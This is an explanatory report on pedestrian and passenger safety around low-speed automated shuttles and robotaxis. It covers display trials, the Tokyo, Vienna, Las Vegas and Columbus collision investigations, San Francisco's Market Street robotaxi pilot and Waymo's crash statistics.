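### From online surveys to real shuttles

Much of the support for displays comes from studies of how people feel. In an online study, Lau and colleagues showed 155 people an automated car and an automated bus in a shared space, with different light signals. With both vehicles, people felt safer when the light changed to show what the vehicle was about to do or had detected than when it was static or absent. They felt safer with the car than with the bus. The study did not measure whether they would have crossed more safely.

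The Austrian project that Mirnig and colleagues describe shows how much online preferences can differ from what works outdoors. In its first online survey, 83 people watched animations of a shuttle with symbols, arrows or light bars. Symbols were the most popular in four of the five situations, and light bars were generally the least popular. In each situation, fewer than 4 per cent preferred no display.

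The team then put revised displays on a real shuttle at a driver training centre, where ten pedestrians and four car drivers encountered it. People looked around and rarely watched an animation to the end. A full countdown took about seven seconds. For its trials on public roads, the team went back to a simple light strip because drivers could understand it at a glance.

The countdown was more useful to pedestrians. With the other displays, or with none, people in the way kept the shuttle from setting off on time or made it stop again. Ten curious pedestrians are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense. Pedestrians can't tell from a stationary shuttle's movement when it will leave, and people in the CityMobil2 survey had said they wanted to know when one was about to start. Displays may therefore be more useful for announcing a departure than for confirming a stop.

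On public roads near Salzburg and in Vienna, two shuttles carried a light strip below the windscreen. In one version, the strip turned red when the shuttle was going first and green when it was yielding. In the other, a pale blue bar filled up or emptied. Conflicts at junctions were already rare with the strip off, and both versions reduced them slightly. The pattern made little difference, and red and green did not cause significantly more failures, despite the confusion among the experts in Sydney. But the trials took place during the pandemic, when few people were out walking, so they measured only encounters with motor vehicles.

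A trial on the island of Ormøya, near Oslo, also targeted drivers. Some shuttles carried a rear sign warning people to take care when overtaking. These shuttles braked strongly 0.86 times per kilometre, compared with 1.20 for shuttles without the sign, but their most severe braking was slightly more common, at 0.28 times per kilometre against 0.24. The researchers urge caution because they had little control over conditions and did not know what caused each stop.

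They also interviewed 28 people along the route, most of whom passed through every day. Twenty-three said they understood the sign. When asked what it meant, most talked about how slow the shuttle was or how hard it was to overtake, and few gave the message its designers intended.

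## Collisions at low speed in Tokyo and Vienna, and what they revealed

Lights and displays can't warn a pedestrian who is blind or looking at a phone. Low-speed shuttles collided with one pedestrian in Vienna in 2019 and another in Tokyo in 2021, and apparently neither had noticed the shuttle. Both had only minor injuries, but the Tokyo collision led to an unusually detailed official investigation.

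### Tokyo: half a minute at a T-junction

During the 2021 Olympic and Paralympic Games, Toyota ran up to 11 of its e-Palette shuttles at a time around the athletes' village. Each was 5.3 m long, held 14 people including the operator, and had a top speed of 19 km/h. The village streets had kerbs, pavements and marked crossings, but were closed to non-Games vehicles.

At about 2 pm on 26 August, a shuttle turned right at a T-junction with no traffic lights near the main dining hall. Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, walked onto the crossing and collided with its left side. He injured his left leg, and BBC's *Tokyo 2020* reports that cuts and bruises kept him out of his event.

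Toyota (2021) published an analysis four days later. By its account, the shuttle detected a person at the junction and stopped. The operator checked that it was safe, restarted the shuttle, and then began to slow it manually. The sensors detected a pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator also applied the emergency brakes, but the collision happened before the shuttle stopped.

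Two years later, a national committee on automated-vehicle accidents (自動運転車事故調査委員会) published its own report, *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), which uses the shuttle's control records and camera footage to time each step.

| Seconds before the shuttle stopped | Event | Automatic or manual |
|---|---|---|
| 28.1 | Sensors detect someone else near the crossing, and the shuttle later slows down | Automatic |
| 14 | A guide holds out a lit baton to keep pedestrians back | |
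| 9.1 | The operator presses "GO" just before the shuttle comes to a halt | Manual |
| 5 | The operator looks towards Kitazono, who is on the pavement | |
| 4 | The shuttle enters the crossing as Kitazono turns towards it | Automatic |
| 2.2 | The operator presses "SLOW DOWN" | Manual |
| 1.3 | Sensors detect Kitazono within 50 cm of the shuttle's side, and normal braking starts | Automatic |
| 1.0 | Sensors detect him within 30 cm, and emergency braking starts | Automatic |
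| 0.9 after stopping | The operator presses the emergency stop | Manual |

This differs from Toyota's account in that the shuttle had not quite stopped when the operator restarted it, and that the operator pressed the emergency stop only after the shuttle had stopped.

The software did all the steering and accelerating. The operator could only start, slow or stop the shuttle. He was still responsible for watching the road and avoiding collisions, so the investigators classed the shuttle as Level 2.

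### Why the shuttle braked so late

The shuttle's sensors could detect people at some distance, but its software braked only for people in certain areas. One was a strip along the shuttle's path, extending 30 cm beyond the vehicle on each side. Another was the space within 50 cm of its front and sides. Near a crossing, the shuttle also braked for people on the crossing or on the pavement beside it.

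When the operator pressed "GO", the software stopped braking for people on the pavement. Otherwise, a guide standing beside the crossing could have kept the shuttle there indefinitely. From then on, only the operator could judge whether someone on the pavement was about to cross. The software did not react to Kitazono until he was half a metre from the shuttle's side. At his walking speed of 1.2 m/s, he would cover that distance in

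0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.4 seconds

No shuttle could stop from 6 km/h that quickly without throwing its passengers about. The investigators said the designers had not intended these braking areas to prevent collisions with people approaching from the side.

The operator's own braking also took effect slowly. For about 0.6 seconds after he pressed "SLOW DOWN", the shuttle sped up slightly, from 6.1 to 6.3 km/h, because the software eased from acceleration into braking to keep passengers from losing their balance. The shuttle then took another 1.6 seconds to stop. If its speed fell evenly, it travelled about 2.4 m after he pressed the button, compared with 1.4 m under the earlier stopping-distance assumptions.

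The investigators also thought the operator had reacted late, because he could have foreseen that Kitazono would cross when Kitazono turned towards the crossing, 4 seconds before the shuttle stopped. A car driver takes 0.6 to 1 second to move a foot to the brake, so they estimated the delay at 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. They could not establish whether an emergency stop when the operator pressed "SLOW DOWN" would have prevented the collision, because Toyota did not provide figures for how quickly the brakes took effect.

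When an operator pressed the emergency stop, the control room told every other shuttle to wait at a nearby stop, and specialists had to come and return the stopped vehicle to the depot. Operators still pressed it 42 times during the Olympic period, but the disruption may have encouraged them to try gentler braking first.

The emergency stop also cut power to the computer before it had saved the detailed sensor data from the collision. The investigators recommended that automated vehicles store such data reliably, especially since there may be no driver to interview.

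### Two guides instead of traffic lights

Toyota had asked for traffic lights at every crossing in the village. Toyota said the organisers refused because of the cost, the digging and the lack of any plan for lights there after the Games. They also rejected temporary lights because there was no power supply.

Toyota thought the junction needed six guides. The organisers first posted two volunteers there, but withdrew them after they caused confusion by directing vehicles. The junction then had no guides until the organisers sent two security guards as more athletes arrived.

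Toyota concluded that two guards could not watch people and vehicles moving in several directions, and could not coordinate adequately with the shuttle operators. The security company had also misread the guards' manual. The manual gave shuttles priority, by which the organisers meant priority over other vehicles, but the company thought this included pedestrians and trained guards to hold people back until a shuttle had passed.

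The guard held out a baton that Kitazono probably couldn't see. The company had told guards to call out to anyone who might cross, but this guard didn't realise that Kitazono was visually impaired and expected him to stop. The operator may have relied on the guard, since guards had repeatedly held pedestrians back and asked operators to drive through promptly. The investigators could not interview Kitazono, the guard or the operator, so they had to infer much of what each expected.

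Toyota (2019) had announced the shuttle as a Level 4 vehicle, and the investigators thought this could have added to the confusion among those involved about how much it depended on its operator.

Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022) reports that the police referred the operator to prosecutors on 6 January 2022 on suspicion of negligent driving causing injury, and that he admitted the offence. The police found nothing wrong with the vehicle. This is compatible with the committee's report, since the operator's task can be easy to get wrong even when the vehicle works as designed.

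Toyota restarted the service on 31 August. Operators now controlled acceleration, braking and stopping themselves. The shuttles made louder approach sounds and carried a second member of safety staff. The number of guides at junctions rose from 6 to more than 20, with separate teams for vehicles and pedestrians.

The service ended on 4 September, so there was little time to find out whether these changes made it safer. The changes also removed much of the reason for automating it, because with all 11 shuttles running and 20 guides on duty, the service would need at least 42 staff to carry at most 132 passengers at a time.

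### How visually impaired people detect a shuttle

A person who cannot see a vehicle has to rely on its sound and the layout of the street. Someone with a white cane can feel the kerb where the pavement ends, and raised dots in the paving can mark a crossing. A shared space with a level surface may have neither, so a blind pedestrian may not know when she has entered the vehicles' path. She also can't use eye contact or gestures to settle who goes first.

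The Tokyo junction had a kerb, and raised dots marked the crossing in line with Japanese guidance. The organisers had also laid temporary guiding strips along the main walking routes, but not on the pavement Kitazono was using. The investigators doubted that the paving had affected how he walked. Even good tactile paving only shows pedestrians where the road is, so they still have to find out whether a vehicle is coming.

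People in CityMobil2's focus groups pointed out that a quiet electric shuttle is hard to locate by ear. The Tokyo shuttle had a device that met the Japanese standard for approach sounds, but the investigators could not tell whether Kitazono had heard it, partly because they did not know how noisy the street was.

Making the sound louder gives people more warning. In the open, the sound of a small source falls by

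20 × log₁₀(r₂/r₁) decibels

as the distance from it grows from r₁ to r₂. Doubling the distance at which people can hear a shuttle therefore requires about 6 decibels more. If someone could previously hear it from 5 m away, she can now hear it from 10 m. At 6 km/h, that gives her 6 seconds' warning instead of 3. At 12 km/h, she gets only 3 seconds even with the louder sound, so slowing the shuttle down is as effective as raising the volume and disturbs the neighbours less.

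Pedestrians also can't tell from a continuous sound what the shuttle will do next. In Tokyo, the shuttle slowed almost to a halt and then accelerated, so someone listening could have thought it was giving way. A distinct sound before the shuttle sets off would help, and many people in the CityMobil2 survey had asked for one.

The investigators recommended that cities consider traffic lights accessible to blind people, and warning sounds from approaching vehicles, in places many visually impaired people are likely to use. They also suggested separate signal phases for pedestrians and automated vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Add Auditory-Warning Systems to AV Shuttles to Ensure Pedestrian Safety* (2023) also recommends warning sounds, along with more human oversight, and notes that several layers of protection can fail together.

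It also reports that the shuttle was moving at 1 to 2 km/h when it hit Kitazono. The committee gives no impact speed, but its timings suggest that the shuttle may have been moving faster. The shuttle was still travelling at about 6 km/h when it was 1.6 seconds from stopping, and Kitazono was within 30 cm of it about 0.6 seconds later.

### Vienna: a collision with no published explanation

The Vienna collision, on 18 July 2019, left a woman of about 30 with a scratched knee. It happened in Seestadt Aspern, a new suburb where two Navya shuttles had been running since June. Their 2.2 km route had ten stops, including one at an underground station, so they served as a last-mile link.

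Accounts of the Vienna collision differ on whether the shuttle hit the pedestrian or she walked into it. *Driverless Bus Hits Pedestrian in Vienna, Halting Trials* (Insurance Journal, 2019) cites a report by the Austrian broadcaster ORF that the shuttle struck her in the knee at 12 km/h. In *Smartphone zombie halts Vienna driverless bus test* (The Local, 2019), a spokeswoman for the transport company cites witnesses who said the woman was wearing headphones and looking at her phone when she walked into the shuttle. The shuttle then stopped by itself, and a supervisor was on board. The manufacturer also said she had walked into the side of the shuttle, according to *Navya suspends autonomous bus trials in Vienna after collision* (Silicon Republic, 2019).

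The manufacturer and the transport company both had an interest in this version, but it is plausible. If it is right, the collision was much like the one in Tokyo, except that a louder approach sound might not have helped, because people wearing headphones in the Linz experiment couldn't reliably hear a robot's warnings.

The transport company suspended the trial. A spokesperson said staff were analysing the shuttle's logs and would keep both vehicles in the garage until they knew what had happened (MediaPost, *Driverless Bus, Pedestrian Collision Halts Vienna Trials*, 2019).

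The public project record does not give the result. FFG's *auto.Bus*, an entry in the Austrian research funding agency's database, lists the project's aims, partners and end date (July 2021) but does not mention the collision. The Austrian government has published a collection of test reports, Bundesministerium für Klimaschutz's *Testberichte* (2020). It includes only the kinds of information that testers had marked as publishable when they applied for permission, before the tests took place.

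The Drive's *NAVYA Shuttle Incidents Show Risks Of Even A Low-Speed Rush To Autonomy* attributes the Vienna collision partly to a lack of dedicated side sensors. This may be mistaken, since a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas had two laser scanners on its roof with an all-round view. In Tokyo, the main problem was when the software reacted, not the sensors' range.

To avoid hitting a person who walks towards its side, a shuttle has to start braking while she is still at least

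D = u × T

away, where u is her walking speed and T the time the shuttle needs to stop. With the speed and stopping time from Tokyo, D is 1.2 × 2.2, or about 2.6 m. On a busy street, a shuttle that braked for everyone within 2.6 m of its sides would hardly move. In La Rochelle, more than half of all recorded interactions were people passing alongside. The software therefore has to predict which of them will turn towards the shuttle, and Kitazono turned only 4 seconds before it stopped.

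Even if a shuttle stopped in time, someone who hadn't noticed it could still walk into it, but they would not be in danger of falling under a moving wheel.

### Las Vegas: an attendant who couldn't reach the horn

The Drive's broader criticism is that Navya's shuttles could respond to danger only by stopping. On 8 November 2017, this left one in the way of a reversing truck in Las Vegas. The shuttle was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on its first day with passengers.

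*Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how a reversing truck hit a stationary shuttle. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck 45 m away. The shuttle began to slow at 30 m and stopped about 3 m short, as its designers intended. The attendant had pressed the emergency stop just before it halted. The truck kept reversing while the attendant slapped the window and the passengers waved, and 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped, one of the truck's front tyres hit it. Nobody was hurt.

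The attendant could sound the horn or reverse the shuttle only with a hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. A journalist on board, quoted in The Drive, saw about 20 feet (6 m) of empty road behind the shuttle. With the controller in hand, the attendant would probably have had time to reverse, and certainly to sound the horn.

Keolis, the company running the service, had told federal regulators that it would position trained staff where they could take control if necessary. The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the truck driver, who reversed into the alley and expected the shuttle to stop far enough away. It found that the attendant's lack of access to manual control also contributed. Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

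The new rule solved only part of the problem. The attendant told investigators that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched company policy. An attendant who has never practised backing the vehicle away from danger may not manage it in 11 seconds, even with the controller in hand.

The same applies to the argument that an automated shuttle is safe because someone on board can intervene. Toyota's operators had about 33 hours of practical instruction at its training site and 98 hours of online classes, followed by weeks of practice in the village. The Tokyo operator still had only a few seconds to notice Kitazono's change of direction and choose between two ways of braking. Investigators thought the unusual controls might have affected his response, but said they would need further study, such as simulator tests, to find out.

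Remote staff would not necessarily do better. Navya could watch the Las Vegas shuttle from its control centre in Lyon and was technically able to drive it from there, but did not because the network delay made remote driving unsafe.

### Columbus: a hard stop that hurt a passenger

Toyota limited its shuttles' braking to protect passengers, which somewhat increased the risk to people outside. Harder braking can endanger passengers instead. On 20 February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly while travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h), and a passenger slipped from her seat to the floor. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that she was injured and that the US road safety regulator stopped 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers.

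A slight deviation in the steering, not a pedestrian, triggered the shuttle's stop, according to Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the service. EasyMile, quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020), called the stop "the safest response". That may be true when a steering fault could send a vehicle into a crowd, but a system that brakes hard in every uncertain situation will sometimes hurt passengers without protecting anyone.

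Other shuttles have braked hard with nothing in the way. According to the final report on a pilot by the Swiss transport operator VBSH (2020), one of its shuttles braked fully after losing satellite positioning.

A passenger sitting on a flat seat without a belt, facing forwards, starts to slide when the deceleration exceeds

a = μg

where μ is the friction coefficient between clothes and seat, and g is 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.3, she slides at about 3 m/s². For a child who steps out 2.5 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 12 km/h, the shuttle would have to brake at nearly 7 m/s² to stop in time, even if its brakes took effect within half a second.

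Seat belts would ease this conflict, and the US regulator required them before EasyMile's shuttles could carry passengers again. If everyone is wearing a belt, engineers can allow harder braking for pedestrians. But operators would have to stop carrying standing passengers, which would have reduced the Las Vegas shuttle's capacity from 15 to 11. They would also have to make sure people wear their belts on rides of only a few minutes.

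EasyMile also changed its software to reduce unnecessary stops. Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* reports that operators received more training, but still advises passengers to expect sudden stops. That advice may deter people with poor balance, who are among those who would benefit most from a shuttle to the station.

### Rochester: the car behind the shuttle

On streets with other traffic, drivers may overtake a shuttle that has stopped for a pedestrian. Road safety researchers call this a "multiple threat" when the shuttle keeps the pedestrian and the overtaking driver from seeing each other.

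People had reported aggressive following and overtaking near crossings on the route of the Med City Mover, an automated shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota. Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024) investigated these reports in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*. They interviewed operators and manufacturers, and observed traffic on 27 days at junctions on and off the route. They also rode the shuttle, compared it with a car that a researcher drove along the same route, and tested drivers in a simulator.

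Together, the studies found more overtaking and more multiple-threat passing near the shuttle. Morris and colleagues attributed this to the shuttle's very low speed, the queues behind it and its unclear signals. They warned that the overtaking could also cause sideswipes and rear-end collisions.

The length of the queue depends strongly on the shuttle's speed. If nobody overtakes, the number of cars that catch up with it over a stretch of road is

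N = qL(1/s − 1/v)

where q is the number of cars per hour, L the length of the stretch, s the shuttle's speed and v the speed of other traffic. With 300 cars an hour travelling at 45 km/h, a shuttle moving at 15 km/h collects about seven cars in 500 m. At 25 km/h, it collects fewer than three.

Morris and colleagues therefore recommended that shuttles travel closer to the speed of surrounding traffic. Drivers would be less tempted to overtake, but a faster shuttle takes longer to stop and does more harm if it hits someone. A city could instead slow the other traffic, or have the shuttle pull over regularly so that cars can pass well away from a crossing.

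The shuttle could also show drivers why it has stopped. The researchers tested turn signals, hazard lights and a screen with a pedestrian symbol and the words "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING". A driver who sees only flashing hazard lights may think the shuttle has broken down and that it is safe to go round. But text has to be large enough to read from several cars back, and people may think they understand a message but miss the intended warning, as happened with the sign on the Ormøya shuttles.

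### Eiheiji and the collisions since 2023

Later collisions have shown that shuttles can have trouble even on simple routes. In Eiheiji, a town in central Japan, small automated carts run along a former railway line, now a path for cyclists and pedestrians. The Japanese transport ministry's *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可* describes an earlier stage in which one remote operator supervised three carts. The carts follow a cable in the ground at no more than 12 km/h, and their operating domain excludes darkness, fog, heavy rain and icy surfaces.

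In March 2023, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) approved a cart that needed no driver on board or at a remote desk, the first Level 4 approval of its kind in the country (*国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について*, 2023). That October, a cart carrying four passengers hit a bicycle parked beside the path. AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* reports that nobody on board was hurt and that the town suspended the service.

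The cart hit a parked bicycle on a fixed route, at low speed and away from cars, which are about the best conditions a shuttle can have. It couldn't steer round obstacles because it had to follow the cable. The damage was trivial, but a person who changes direction at the last moment is harder to avoid than a parked bicycle.

Two other Japanese collisions involved Level 2 buses and injured nobody. A bus in Tokoname damaged property in January 2024. Aisan Technology's *愛知県常滑市での、自動運転バスによる物損事故後の運行再開について* (2024) attributes the accident to the way the operator had set up the system for that route. In May 2026, a bus linking Komatsu's railway station and airport scraped a kerb in the station forecourt with only the driver on board. Komatsu City's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* (2026) describes how investigators analysed the bus's data, inspected its steering and re-enacted the manoeuvre at the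 depot and the station.

These three cases are known because officials or operators disclosed them, so they can't show how often shuttles hit pedestrians or cyclists worldwide. Minor collisions may never receive a public investigation. *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2019) reports that, according to an NTSB official, the agency would not normally have investigated a crash as small as the one in Las Vegas.

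A clean record from a single trial is also weak evidence. If a shuttle hits no pedestrians in H hours, the highest collision rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

3/H

The Las Vegas shuttle ran for 1,515 hours during its year-long pilot. Even if it never hit a pedestrian, the true rate could have been as high as one collision every 505 hours, or about every seven weeks for a shuttle running ten hours a day.

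Near misses would provide more information, since they are much more common. A list of collisions would omit the 14 near misses filmed in La Rochelle and Trikala, for example. The US regulator required Keolis to report both crashes and near misses in Las Vegas within 24 hours. If regulators published such reports with the hours driven, cities could compare services before anyone was seriously hurt.

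## Market Street in San Francisco: robotaxis admitted to a car-free street

In August 2025, San Francisco began letting robotaxis stop for passengers on Market Street, its main downtown street, which it had closed to private cars in 2020. Waymo's robotaxis are faster than the shuttles in Tokyo and Vienna. But because they have a good safety record, much of the dispute was about whether the street should have more cars of any kind.

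### A street for buses, taxis and bicycles

Buses, streetcars, taxis, delivery vans and bicycles still use Market Street, so it is not a pedestrianised area. Before the pandemic, passengers boarded public transport there 250,000 times a day, according to *Fact Sheet* (2025), which four walking, cycling and transit groups published to oppose the robotaxis.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which manages the city's streets and runs its Muni buses and streetcars, removed private cars from Market Street mainly to improve safety and speed up transit. Mass Transit's *San Francisco bans cars along a 2.2-mile Market Street corridor* reports that the street had five of the city's ten worst intersections for collisions that injured people walking or cycling. Better Market Street's *About Quick Build* lists other changes made at the same time, including a longer Muni-only lane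 and 100 new loading zones on the cross streets.

The ban exempted commercial vehicles, which at the time were mostly taxis and delivery vans. Waymo owns its cars and gives them commercial plates, so it could legally have used the street all along. Mission Local reports that the company had stayed away out of politeness. Most Uber and Lyft drivers use their own cars, which the ban covers.

| Date | Change |
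|---|---|
| January 2020 | The city bans private cars between 10th Street and Steuart Street |
| April 2025 | Mayor Daniel Lurie invites Waymo, which begins mapping the street |
| 26 August 2025 | Waymo may use seven loading zones from 9 am to 4 pm and 7 pm to 6 am. A limited number of Uber Black and Lyft Black cars, a premium service with commercial plates, may use them from 7 pm to 6 am |
| 15 December 2025 | All three services may use the zones at any hour |
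| Autumn 2026 | The SFMTA's evaluation is due |

### Access, recovery and the fear of more cars

Lurie argued that easier access would bring people back to downtown theatres, hotels and restaurants. *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street* (San Francisco Mayor's Office) quotes local businesses that expected more customers. The four campaign groups replied that nobody had data linking car traffic to better retail, office or tourist trade. The owner of a bicycle shop on the street thought more cars would mean fewer pedestrians and customers (48 Hills, 2025).

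Neither side can prove much from the street's recent history. The ban began only two months before the pandemic emptied the city's offices, so the losses some merchants blame on it may have come from the pandemic instead. Passengers could already get out at a loading zone on a cross street, so the new stops saved them only a short walk.

That walk matters most to disabled people. LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired is headquartered on Market Street, with one of the seven loading zones outside. In *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles To Market Street*, published by the San Francisco Mayor's Office, LightHouse's chief executive, Brandon Cox, predicted that Waymo would be a "game-changer" for its students. LightHouse belongs to Waymo's accessibility network, so it isn't neutral, but a blind passenger dropped at the door plainly has an easier journey than one who has to find the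 way from a side street. Mission Local countered that Muni can serve disabled travellers too, with equipment such as wheelchair lifts, but a lift doesn't help a blind person get from the bus stop to the door.

Opponents worried more about the consequences of admitting Waymo than about its driving. At an SFMTA board meeting described in Streetsblog California's *SFMTA Director*, Christopher White of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition said that Uber, Lyft and private drivers were already demanding the same access. Other speakers expected stalled robotaxis to hold up buses and streetcars. Muni was about to shorten several bus routes on the street, and Chris Arvin, a member of an SFMTA advisory council, told Mission Local that the city was favouring $20 rides over $2.75 ones.

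### Where the 40 and 14 per cent come from

Opponents often said that the ban had cut collisions by 40 per cent and made buses up to 14 per cent faster. Axios' *Market Street opening to robotaxis and rideshares* (2025) repeats the first figure without giving its origin. *Fact Sheet* reports an average of 82 injury collisions a year from 2016 to 2019 and 46 a year after the ban. This is a 44 per cent fall, which the campaigners rounded down to 40. The campaigners did not name the dataset.

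Other counts from before the ban are higher. Intelligent Transport's *San Francisco's Market Street becomes car-free* reports more than 100 injury collisions a year since 2014, perhaps for a different length of street. A speaker from Walk San Francisco, one of the groups behind *Fact Sheet*, told the SFMTA board that someone had been seriously hurt more than twice a week. That is also over 100 a year, which is impossible if there were only 82 injury collisions of any severity.

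A fall from 82 to 46 collisions a year is too large to be chance, but the ban may not explain all of it. Muni's citywide ridership in 2024 was only 75 per cent of its 2019 level. If activity on Market Street had fallen as much, and collisions in proportion, the street would have had about 62 collisions a year without the ban. That would leave a drop of 25 per cent, from 62 to 46, that the ban might explain. This is only an illustration, and a comparison with similar streets that kept their cars would be better evidence.

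The 14 per cent figure for buses describes the best case, and the average is a fairer guide. Planetizen's *Car-Free Market Street Benefits Micromobility, Transit Without Ruining Car Commutes, Studies Say* quotes an SFMTA spokeswoman as saying in March 2020 that Muni lines were running 6 per cent faster on average and that some had cut their travel time by 12 per cent. These figures cover only the first weeks of the ban, but they predate the lockdown, so emptier streets cannot explain them.

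### What the city has measured

The SFMTA decided to check whether transit travel times rose by more than 5 per cent or became more than 10 per cent more variable. Staff reported in slides for its board, *Mid-Market Street Loading Evaluation* (2025), that neither had happened. The average trip between 8th and Beale streets took 10.1 minutes in July 2025, before the service began, and 10.0 minutes in October.

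This was a weak test because the travel times come from weekday peak hours, when the companies had agreed not to operate. The figures could have reflected an indirect effect, such as private drivers following the robotaxis onto the street, but not delays to buses waiting behind a robotaxi at a loading zone.

The injury data are too few to show much either. The slides report no injury collisions involving the three services in September, and October data were not yet available. Mass Transit's *Waymo, Uber and Lyft could expand operations on Market Street* (2025) reports none in either month, based on preliminary data. By the 3/H rule used earlier for shuttle trials, two months without a collision are consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 a month, or 18 a year, compared with an average of 46 a year for the whole street.

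The city then extended the hours, although the board had not voted on the pilot at its December meeting. *SFMTA Board Must Close the Loophole in Car-Free Market Street* (Streetsblog San Francisco, 2025) describes the Bicycle Coalition's long campaign for a public debate, which ended with a staff report but no vote.

By April 2026, Waymo was not using the loading zones. SFGate's *Illegal cars on Market Street surge after Mayor Lurie welcomes Waymo* (2026) reports that SFMTA planner Jenny Delumo told city supervisors only Uber Black had taken up the offer in earnest, while Lyft Black was trying a few trips. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in Broke-Ass Stuart's *Are Cars Coming Back to San Francisco's Market Street?*, said the available stops would require double parking, which could delay transit. So LightHouse had not seen the benefit it had hoped for, and the city had learned little about how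 robotaxis affect such a street.

Meanwhile, more private drivers were using Market Street illegally, apparently because they saw ride-hailing cars there and thought it had reopened. White had described the same thing in December. SFGate gives no figure for the increase, and neither account rules out other causes, such as weaker enforcement. The explanation is plausible, though, because an Uber Black car looks much like a private car.

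SFMTA's project web page, *Mid-Market Street Loading Evaluation*, schedules final results for autumn 2026. In late November it still listed them as pending, but it also listed stages that had finished a year earlier as pending. Trucks, which the ban never covered, remain a danger on the street. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Market Street Archives* records that a truck driver killed a scooter rider there in August 2026.

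### Waymo's record with pedestrians

There is so little data from Market Street that the best evidence on the danger to pedestrians comes from Waymo's driving elsewhere. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km) in five urban areas up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, whoever was at fault. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance, a reduction of about 93 per cent.

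The human figure depends on several choices, roughly as follows:

expected crashes = M × r/(1 − u)

M is the distance Waymo drove, and r is the rate of police-recorded injury crashes for human-driven cars, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The share of injury crashes not reported to the police, u, is 32 per cent, from a national estimate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would still be 89 per cent. Seven is a small count, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

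The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar result for injuries by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the company's crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This avoids estimating how many minor crashes human drivers leave unreported, but it relies on the researchers' judgement.

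| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Human baseline | Adjusted to the places where Waymo drives | All drivers in the same urban areas |
| Fewer injury crashes, all areas | 82% | 81% |
| Fewer crashes in San Francisco | 90% (injury crashes) | 35% (all crashes worth reporting to police) |

The two San Francisco figures differ partly because they count different crashes, and probably also because of the baseline. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including suburbs, but Waymo drove mostly in denser places, where crashes are more common. That would make Waymo look less safe than it was. The IIHS sample is also small, with only 64 driverless crashes across all cities (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

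Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, pointed out that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people inside to injure, according to The Verge Today. This doesn't affect the pedestrian figures, because pedestrians are outside the car. The group also noted how little Waymo has driven compared with the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. The low mileage matters little for comparing injuries but is a serious problem for comparing deaths. Drivers in the United States kill roughly 7,300 pedestrians a year. At that rate, they would kill about 0.6 over the distance Waymo has driven, so even if Waymo's cars had killed none, that wouldn't show they are less likely to kill pedestrians.

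Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results also can't be applied to other operators. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published the mileage they needed.

Streetsblog San Francisco's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash counts miss dangers such as cars that park in bicycle lanes or block emergency vehicles. Waymo's method does omit some of these dangers, because it counts only crashes in which something touched a moving or temporarily stopped Waymo. If a cyclist swerved around a double-parked robotaxi and a bus hit her, the crash would not appear in the comparison.

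### The collisions and investigations of 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, Los Angeles County. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

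Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If that is right, a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. A braking car's speed at impact is given by

u² = v² − 2ad

where v is its speed before braking, a the deceleration and d the distance over which it brakes. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph means that 2ad was 17² − 6², or 253. For a car travelling at 15 mph, v² is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the place where the car hit her.

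A car within the speed limit can still be going too fast for the clear space ahead. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into whether the Waymo car was driving cautiously enough near children, double-parked vehicles and a crossing guard.

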